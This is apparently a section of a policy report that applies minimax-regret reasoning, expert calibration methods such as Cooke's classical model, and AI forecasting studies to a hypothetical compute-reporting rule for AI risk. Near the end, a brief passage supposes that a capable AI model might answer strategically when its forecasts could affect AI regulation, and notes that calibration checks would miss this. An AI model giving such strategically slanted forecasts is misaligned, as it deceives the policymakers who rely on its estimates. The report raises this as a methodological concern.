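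A government may be able to apply a policy to only a share $\delta$ of the cases. Suppose that both the benefits and the costs are proportional to that share. In the first example, the full policy is worth between −$15 million and +$50 million. If the policy turns out to be good, the government has missed up to $50(1-\delta)$ million by leaving some cases out, and if it turns out to be bad, the government has lost up to $15\delta$ million on the cases it included.

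Raising $\delta$ reduces the first regret and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

$$50(1-\delta)=15\delta,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad\delta=\frac{50}{65}\approx 77\%$$

The greatest regret is then about $11.5 million, compared with $15 million for full adoption and $50 million for none. In general, if the status quo has a known value $W$ and the new policy has a value between $L$ and $U$, with $W$ between them, Manski's share is $(U-W)/(U-L)$. For the additive bias range, the share is 50/115, or 43%, so a government that would reject full adoption would still adopt part of the rule.

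Manski introduces the idea with an imaginary disease, x-pox, which kills everyone who goes untreated. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency that gives everyone the same treatment will save either the whole population or nobody. If it gives each treatment to half the population, it is certain to save half.

Compute reporting is harder to adopt partially. *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (Manski 2008) makes an exception for policies with large fixed costs, and a reporting scheme needs secure systems and trained officials even if only three developers have to report. Suppose $15 million of the $25 million is fixed. If the effect is 2%, the benefits are $10 million and just cover the remaining $10 million of costs. Any partial scheme then loses $15 million, whatever share of developers it covers, so none has a smaller maximum regret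 than full adoption.

The proportional calculation also assumes that requiring one developer to report doesn't affect outcomes at other developers. This assumption could fail if developers who have to report move their training runs to companies that don't, or if a regulator learns much more from comparing ten reports than from reading one report ten times as carefully. Manski gives carbon emissions as a case where such interactions complicate the analysis, since emissions anywhere affect the climate of the whole planet. A dangerous model can similarly cause harm far from the developer who trained it.

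Governments already use random selection for tax audits and jury service, but choosing developers at random may still seem unfair. Manski points out that a lottery gives everyone the same chance but not the same treatment. A scheme could require a short notice of every large training run and use a lottery to pick the runs that need a full report. With only a few runs a year, the share picked could still be far from 77%.

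A higher threshold is easier to write into law, and it keeps the largest training runs rather than a random selection. If those runs are the most dangerous, it could be better than a random share. Suppose it lowers the cost to $15 million and keeps 80% of the benefit. Its net value is −$7 million if the full rule would remove 2% of the risk, and +$45 million if the full rule would remove 15%. In the second case the full rule would gain $50 million, so the regret is $5 million. The greatest regret across both cases is $7 million, which is less than for the 77% split.

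If much of the danger comes from smaller models, the same threshold might keep only 40% of the benefit. The gain in the good case would then be $15 million, and the greatest regret would be $35 million. A higher threshold is a different policy, so the analyst would have to ask the experts about it separately.

An expiry date lets the legislature adopt the rule for a limited period. Under the first bounds, a permanent rule could lose up to $150 million over ten years, and rejecting it could forgo up to $500 million. If the rule expires after three years and the government has learned by then that it doesn't work, the loss is at most $45 million. If nobody has learned whether it works, the legislature faces the same choice again.

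Manski illustrates adapting a policy over time with a school district that offers a preparatory course before high school. Without the course, students complete an average of 2.7 grades in four years. With it, the average could at first be anything from 0 to 4, and the formula assigns the course to 32.5% of students. After a year, 90% of those who took it have completed the first grade, which narrows the range to between 0.9 and 3.9 and raises the share assigned to the course to 40%. By the fourth year the average is known to be 3.1, and every new student gets the course.

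A government can't adjust compute reporting this way by counting disasters, because they are too rare. But it could soon learn whether developers file reports and whether officials act on them.

Even when a policy can be partly adopted, there might not be one clear answer about how much of it to adopt. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that when the bounds are wide enough and the data are noisy, infinitely many decision rules share the lowest maximum regret, and some of them recommend noticeably different policies from the same data. They propose using the rule that recommends partial adoption least often. In their main example, where a government extrapolates from trials in other countries, that rule can recommend partial adoption only when the estimated bounds include both gains and losses.

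### Benefits the panel was not asked about

The eight experts estimated only how compute reporting affects the yearly risk of a serious incident, so the bounds may leave out how much the reports help a government write later rules.

Information has this kind of value only if it could change a decision. Suppose that in five years a government must decide whether to pass a stricter safety law, which is equally likely to be worth +$400 million or −$200 million in total. Without more information, it would pass the law, for an expected gain of $100 million. If it learned from compute reports which case was true, it would pass the law only in the good case, for an expected gain of $200 million, so certain knowledge is worth $100 million. If there is a 20% chance that the reports reveal the answer, they are worth $20 million, or $4 million for each of the five years. If the law would be worth passing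 in either case, the reports have no value for this decision.

Agencies sometimes rely on benefits they have not quantified. Sunstein (2024) describes an American rule to improve drivers' view behind their cars. The department responsible cited the risk to very young children and easier parking. Sunstein adds that in some of these accidents parents kill their own children, and that the standard value of a life leaves out the parents' lifelong anguish. These benefits are real, but a supporter of any rule can keep adding to such a list until the rule seems worthwhile.

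The analyst can instead calculate how large the missing benefits would have to be to justify compute reporting. In the first case, benefits of $15 million a year would make it worth its cost anywhere within the bounds. In the last case, that would take $65 million. Under minimax regret, however, $7.5 million would produce a tie in the last case, because the greatest regret from adoption would fall to $57.5 million and the greatest regret from rejection would rise to the same amount. The invented $4 million is therefore too small to change the decision to reject.

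The design of the rule affects how much a government learns. Dudley (2025) asked the White House's budget office for more guidance on designing regulations so that governments can learn from and later evaluate them. For compute reporting, this might mean requiring every developer to use the same format and recording what officials did with each report. The analyst should look as hard for missing costs, such as the theft of commercial secrets held by the regulator, as for missing benefits.

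### Reporting the result

Manski repeats a story, perhaps apocryphal, in which an economist gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number."

Official forecasters can give ranges when they think the uncertainty is large enough. The Congressional Budget Office gave a single figure for the 2010 health care reform's effect on deficits over ten years, but for the following decade it gave a "broad range" of a quarter to a half of one percent of GDP. An analyst of compute reporting can also give a president one number, the 5% at which the rule breaks even, and then explain why the estimates don't show whether the true effect is above or below it.

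Three sentences are enough for the result:

At least five of eight experts consider every value between 4% and 15% plausible for the share of serious AI risk that compute reporting would remove. If their 90% intervals are sound except that they may overestimate the effect by up to a factor of two, the corrected bounds are 2% to 15%, and bounds computed this way contain the true effect on at least 80% of questions. Assuming a 1% yearly chance of $50 billion in damage and a cost of $25 million a year, reporting must remove at least 5% of the risk to cover its cost. Because 5% lies within these bounds, the estimates are not enough to determine whether reporting is worthwhile. If the experts' estimates could be up to 12 percentage points too high, reporting might increase the risk by as much as 8%.

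The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so a press office would be wrong to shorten the second sentence to "there is an 80% chance that the effect is between 2% and 15%".

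## Evidence that would narrow the bounds

The bounds on the effect of compute reporting are wide mainly because nobody knows how biased the eight experts are or how often their 90% intervals contain the truth. An analyst could measure both by giving the experts calibration questions.

Suppose the experts also estimate the effects of 16 other policies whose true effects the analyst knows, and their average estimate is typically 1.6 times the true effect. If the logarithm of this ratio has a standard deviation of 0.5 across the policies, a 95% interval for the panel's bias factor runs from about 1.2 to 2.1. Dividing the majority range of 4% to 15% by these factors gives bounds of 1.9% to 12.2%. Without the data on these policies, the parties might have accepted any factor from 0.5 to 2, which gave bounds of 2% to 30%. The guaranteed coverage falls from 80% to 75%, because the interval for the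 bias factor could also be wrong.

The same answers show how strongly the experts' errors correlate, though less precisely. If two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5 over 20 questions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.8.

### Cooke's classical model

The best-known method based on calibration questions is Cooke's classical model, which gives more weight to experts who answer them well. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out its steps:

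1. For each calibration question, every expert gives a median and the two ends of a 90% interval. These three values create four bins, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
2. The analyst counts how many true answers fall in each bin. Over 20 questions, the expected counts for a well-calibrated expert are 1, 9, 9 and 1.
3. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get counts at least this far from the expected ones.
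4. The information score measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are, compared with an even spread over the range of plausible answers.
5. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Experts with a calibration score below a cutoff get no weight. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score when it is treated as one more expert.
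6. The analyst uses these weights to average the experts' distributions for the question of interest.

For the third step, let $N$ be the number of questions, $s_k$ the share of true answers in bin $k$, and $p_k$ the expected share. The analyst calculates

$$T=2N\sum_{k=1}^{4}s_k\ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

and finds the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom would be at least as large as $T$. The table shows the result for three invented experts who each answer 20 questions about the benefits of policies.

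| Expert | True answers in each bin | $T$ | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 2, 9, 8, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| K | 5, 11, 4, 0 | 14.0 | 0.003 |
| L | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 12.4 | 0.006 |

K and L both score badly, but for different reasons. K is too optimistic, since 16 of the 20 true answers are below K's medians. L's medians are too high as often as too low, but 8 of the answers fall outside L's 90% intervals, instead of the expected 2. Because K's estimates need lowering and L's intervals need widening, an analyst calculating bounds needs the counts as well as the scores.

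Narrow intervals cannot make up for poor calibration. Even if K's information score were twice J's and the cutoff did not exclude K, J would get 99% of their combined weight.

Weighting the experts also cannot remove a bias they all share, so the analyst would still have to correct for any shared bias that the calibration questions revealed.

### Tests of the model and objections to it

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a test by Cooke and Goossens in which teachers at a technical training institution scored significantly better than their students on technical questions, in both calibration and information. The scores therefore seem to reflect real expertise.

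The other test used 45 studies to compare Cooke's weights with equal weights and with relying on the best expert alone. It rated each method by the product of its calibration and information scores, which is also the basis for Cooke's weights. It also used the same questions to set the weights and to evaluate them. Both choices may have favoured Cooke's method. A fairer test would use some of the questions to set the weights and the rest to evaluate them.

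Critics also doubt that a typical study has enough questions. Williams and colleagues cite Bolger and Rowe's argument that ten questions are too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Equal weights avoid this problem because the analyst does not have to estimate them. According to Calleo, other critics object that the weights depend heavily on the choice of questions, and that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, so it may not reward experts most for stating what they really believe.

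Calleo adds that the score assumes unrelated calibration questions. Suppose ten questions are about food prices in ten regions, and an unexpected drought raises all ten prices. An expert with sound intervals could then miss every answer. In simulations with related questions, the standard score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts in a test that should reject 5%. Corrected scores removed most of the excess rejections.

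In three studies, of political violence, of terrorism and conflict, and of oil markets and growth, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, adding more questions can never provide more information than about 15 independent ones would. If the 16 policy questions provided only as much information as 10 independent ones, the interval for the bias factor would widen to 1.1–2.3, and the bounds would widen to 1.7%–13.4%.

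These objections apply most strongly to using the scores to pick out individual experts. A panel's average bias is easier to estimate, and even a rough estimate is useful if the alternative is a range the parties have guessed.

### Which questions resemble compute reporting?

Calibration questions help only if experts make similar errors on them and on the question of interest. Before Britain left the European Union, *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used Cooke's model to forecast food prices, with calibration questions about past changes in those prices. Although both sets of questions concerned the same quantity, an expert could know how prices had moved in ordinary years and still misjudge the effect of a new trade border.

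The gap is larger for compute reporting, because there are no past changes in catastrophic AI risk to ask about. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to check models of such risks. One suggestion was partial validation, or testing the parts of a model that researchers can observe.

For compute reporting, those parts are the filing of reports and the official response. An organiser could ask the experts:

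- How many models will developers notify to the European Commission next year?
- What share of the notices will arrive within the two-week limit?
- After what share of them will officials ask for more information or tests?

The Commission would have to publish the answers or share them with the organiser. Experts who greatly overestimate the number of official responses are probably also too optimistic about the benefits of reporting.

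The records would be useful even without the experts' forecasts. Suppose half of the risk comes from models above the threshold, and officials take some action after 10% of reports. If a dangerous training run is at most twice as likely as an average one to prompt action, officials act on at most 20% of dangerous runs. Their responses to individual reports can then remove at most 10% of the total risk, even if every developer files and every action succeeds. This would lower the upper bound from 15% to 10%, however biased the panel is. But this limit excludes the slower benefits of reporting, and both the 50% share of risk and the factor of two are judgements.

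None of these questions is about a causal effect. An expert could correctly predict the number of notices and still be wrong about how many disasters they prevent, so the organiser should also include questions about the measured effects of other policies, for example in trials whose results are about to appear. If the panel overestimates by a factor of about 1.5 on both kinds of question, there is some reason to expect a similar factor for compute reporting. If the factors are 1.1 for the notices and 3 for the trials, the bias range should include both.

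### Recruiting and questioning the panel

An organiser can reduce dependence before collecting any estimates. If the errors of any two experts on a panel of eight have a correlation of 0.5, the panel is equivalent to 1.8 independent experts. If the panel instead consists of two groups of four, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group and none between them, it is equivalent to 3.2. To reduce the correlation between groups, the organiser could recruit one group from AI laboratories and the other from people who have run reporting schemes in aviation or finance, and give them different background papers. The groups should make their first estimates separately, and the organiser should keep those estimates after any discussion.

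Including both sceptics and supporters shows how far apart the two camps are. If the sceptics were A to D and the supporters E to H, their averages would be 4.8% and 15.3%. The organiser could then ask both camps which step of the process they disagree about, and look for evidence on that step. The overall average could still be biased, because it depends on how many of each the organiser invites.

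*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) shows how detailed questions can reveal where experts disagree. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited used the IDEA protocol to estimate how AI would change ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. They gave separate estimates for parts of the problem, such as the number of attackers and the chance of getting into a network. For each part, they considered AI systems that could solve progressively harder test tasks.

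The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the assumed AI became more capable. Part of the difference may arise simply because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

The experts' reasons were more informative than the spread of their estimates. Some expected AI to bring in new attackers by making the technical work easier. Others thought the main barrier was joining a criminal group, and mentioned one that had required a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI that is good at coding would be good at negotiating a ransom. Researchers could investigate each of these points, which would be harder if the experts had given only a single figure for the total risk.

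Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider intervals when their estimates were far from the group's average, as one might expect from people who know that their colleagues disagree. The correlation between distance and width ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38, so some experts hardly adjusted their intervals. Their estimates could still have been closer to the truth than the group's average.

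The study did not measure anchoring, but Murray and colleagues name it as a risk elsewhere in their work. They showed reviewers a finished model of the risk without AI, which may have drawn the reviewers towards its figures. They suggest asking several experts to build their own models first, which would cost more. A cheaper test for a panel on compute reporting would show a random half of the experts an example answer of 5% and the other half 20%. If the second half gave much higher estimates, the organiser would know that the panel's figures depended on the example.

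### Comparing two policies

Some decisions require only a ranking of policies. Suppose a government can afford only one of two policies that cost the same, compute reporting or audits, and the panel's average estimates of their effects are 10% and 15%. Audits are still better if the experts overestimate both effects by a factor of 3 (making the true effects 3.3% and 5%) or by 3 points (7% and 12%). A bias common to both policies does not change their order, so parties who disagree about the bias can still agree on which policy is better.

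The order changes if the bias factor for audits is more than 1.5 times the one for reporting, which could happen if several of the experts work for auditing firms. In the lost-wallet study, the economists were far too optimistic about the empty wallets but right about the fullest ones, so the error did not cancel and they ranked the two in the wrong order.

Evans and colleagues used their meta-analysis of 104 papers to test how often each of six methods for choosing between two policies picked the one with the larger measured effect. The methods can disagree, for example when five experts estimate the effect of reporting as 1%, 5%, 8%, 10% and 36%, and the same experts, in the same order, estimate the effect of audits as 6%, 9%, 10%, 11% and 14%.

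| Method | Reporting | Audits | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12% | 10% | Reporting |
| Median | 8% | 10% | Audits |
| Most optimistic forecast | 36% | 14% | Reporting |
| Most pessimistic forecast | 1% | 6% | Audits |
| Share of experts who prefer the policy | 20% | 80% | Audits |
| Mean divided by standard deviation | 0.9 | 3.4 | Audits |

The fifth expert alone is responsible for both reporting choices. Evans and colleagues found that some of the six methods beat random guessing, so an organiser should choose the method in advance and not assume that any of them will work.

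Larger panels seem to help with rankings. The Living Library's *policy choice and the wisdom of crowds* summarises a study of policies in Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. Individual experts picked the better of two policies 65% of the time, the average of 10 experts did so about 83% of the time, and the average of 30 did so 86% of the time. We would expect this if much of the bias is common to both policies and cancels when they are compared, because averaging can reduce the individual errors that remain.

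These results come mostly from settings unlike AI regulation. In an earlier presentation by Evans and colleagues, economics and field experiments were by far the most common sources of forecasts. A ranking also does not show whether either policy is worth adopting. If each must remove 6% of the risk to break even, and the panel overestimates both by a factor of 3, the government should adopt neither.

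### Forecasts from AI models

AI models can provide a second set of estimates, and researchers can test them on thousands of questions. Vivalt gave six models the plans for economic studies and asked them to forecast the effects without internet access. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers whose results first became public in 2026. Vivalt tested each model only on results released after its training data ended.

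The newest of the six models, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, a unit that allows comparison of effects on, say, wages and test scores. Using the average effect from the other papers as the prediction would have given a median error of 0.082. For five of the models, the 80% intervals contained the reported effect between 75% and 83% of the time. For the oldest, GPT-5.1, they contained it 65% of the time. The models also gave wider intervals for effects that were harder to predict.

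This is a much better record than anyone has for human experts on AI policy, but an AI law differs from the studies behind it. Of the 39 papers that first qualified, 37 used some form of randomisation. The two exceptions, on school phone bans and on limits to buying sugary drinks with food benefits, are the closest to a law like compute reporting. The sample also favours well-documented studies. Vivalt's procedure produced 14,103 questions, but most had no matching result in the papers. Forecasts also tended to be more accurate for studies with longer descriptions.

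If compute reporting lowers a yearly risk from 2% to 1.8%, the effect is 0.014 standard deviations. An error of 0.053 standard deviations would be nearly four times as large, equivalent to 37% of the original risk. Models might make smaller errors on rare events, but a small median error on ordinary outcomes does not show that they can distinguish a 5% reduction in a rare risk from a 15% one.

Murray and colleagues compared human experts' estimates on a question about AI risk with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they gave five expert personas. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Its estimate of the total risk also sometimes fell when the assumed AI was more capable, which makes little sense. Nobody knows whether the humans or the model were closer to the truth.

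Jackson and colleagues are also concerned about circularity, because the systems that estimate the risk are built in the same way as those that pose it. A more capable model might recognise that its answer could affect how governments regulate AI, and answer strategically. Calibration questions on economic trials would not detect this, for the same reason they would not detect a human campaigner's exaggeration.

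### How many experts is an AI model worth?

Running the same model many times adds little information. When Vivalt repeated identical requests, the two sets of forecasts had an average correlation of 0.97. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts changed by 0.011 standard deviations on average between runs, while its average error was 0.098. Nearly all of the error was therefore the same in both runs, and averaging a hundred runs would barely reduce it.

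Using different models helps somewhat more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make the three models worth 1.2 independent ones. All three also tended to overestimate the chance that the event would happen.

The figure of 0.77 partly reflects chance events that no forecaster could have predicted. If the questions had been about coin tosses and every model had correctly given heads a 50% chance, their errors would have been identical even though no model had made a mistake. The models are also old now.

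In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found on 113 questions that newer models still make similar forecasts. They tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models. The best combination used two forecasts from a model trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score most because its forecasts differed more from the others', although it was only the third most accurate model by itself. With so few questions and no confidence intervals, this exact combination may not be the best elsewhere.

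Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, reached a similar conclusion with 15 models. A statistical method learned to give more weight to models with unusual errors, while individual accuracy hardly affected the weights. On 94 questions settled after all the models' training had ended, the method's average squared error was 0.241, compared with 0.313 for a simple average. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so even the better method showed little skill.

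Douven's study also shows why past events make poor calibration questions for AI. On the original 208 questions, some of which had been settled before the models' training ended, the small models' average forecast had a squared error 36% higher than the large models' average forecast. On the 94 later questions, the gap was 9%. Much of the large models' advantage on the original set seems to have come from answers in their training data.

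AI forecasts are a second source only if the human experts have not relied on them. Spiro looked for such influence in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards what the models would have forecast, but they also moved towards the true answers. After allowing for that, Spiro estimated that people had moved 2.3% of the way towards the models' forecasts, with a 95% interval from −2.7% to 7.3%. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and it measured the later forecasts from February 2023, when few people had used a chatbot for long.

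Experts on a panel may well consult an AI model before answering. If all eight use the same one, they will share its errors, and agreement between the panel and the model is no longer evidence that either is right. The organiser can ask for a first estimate made without AI, then record which models each expert used before giving a second.
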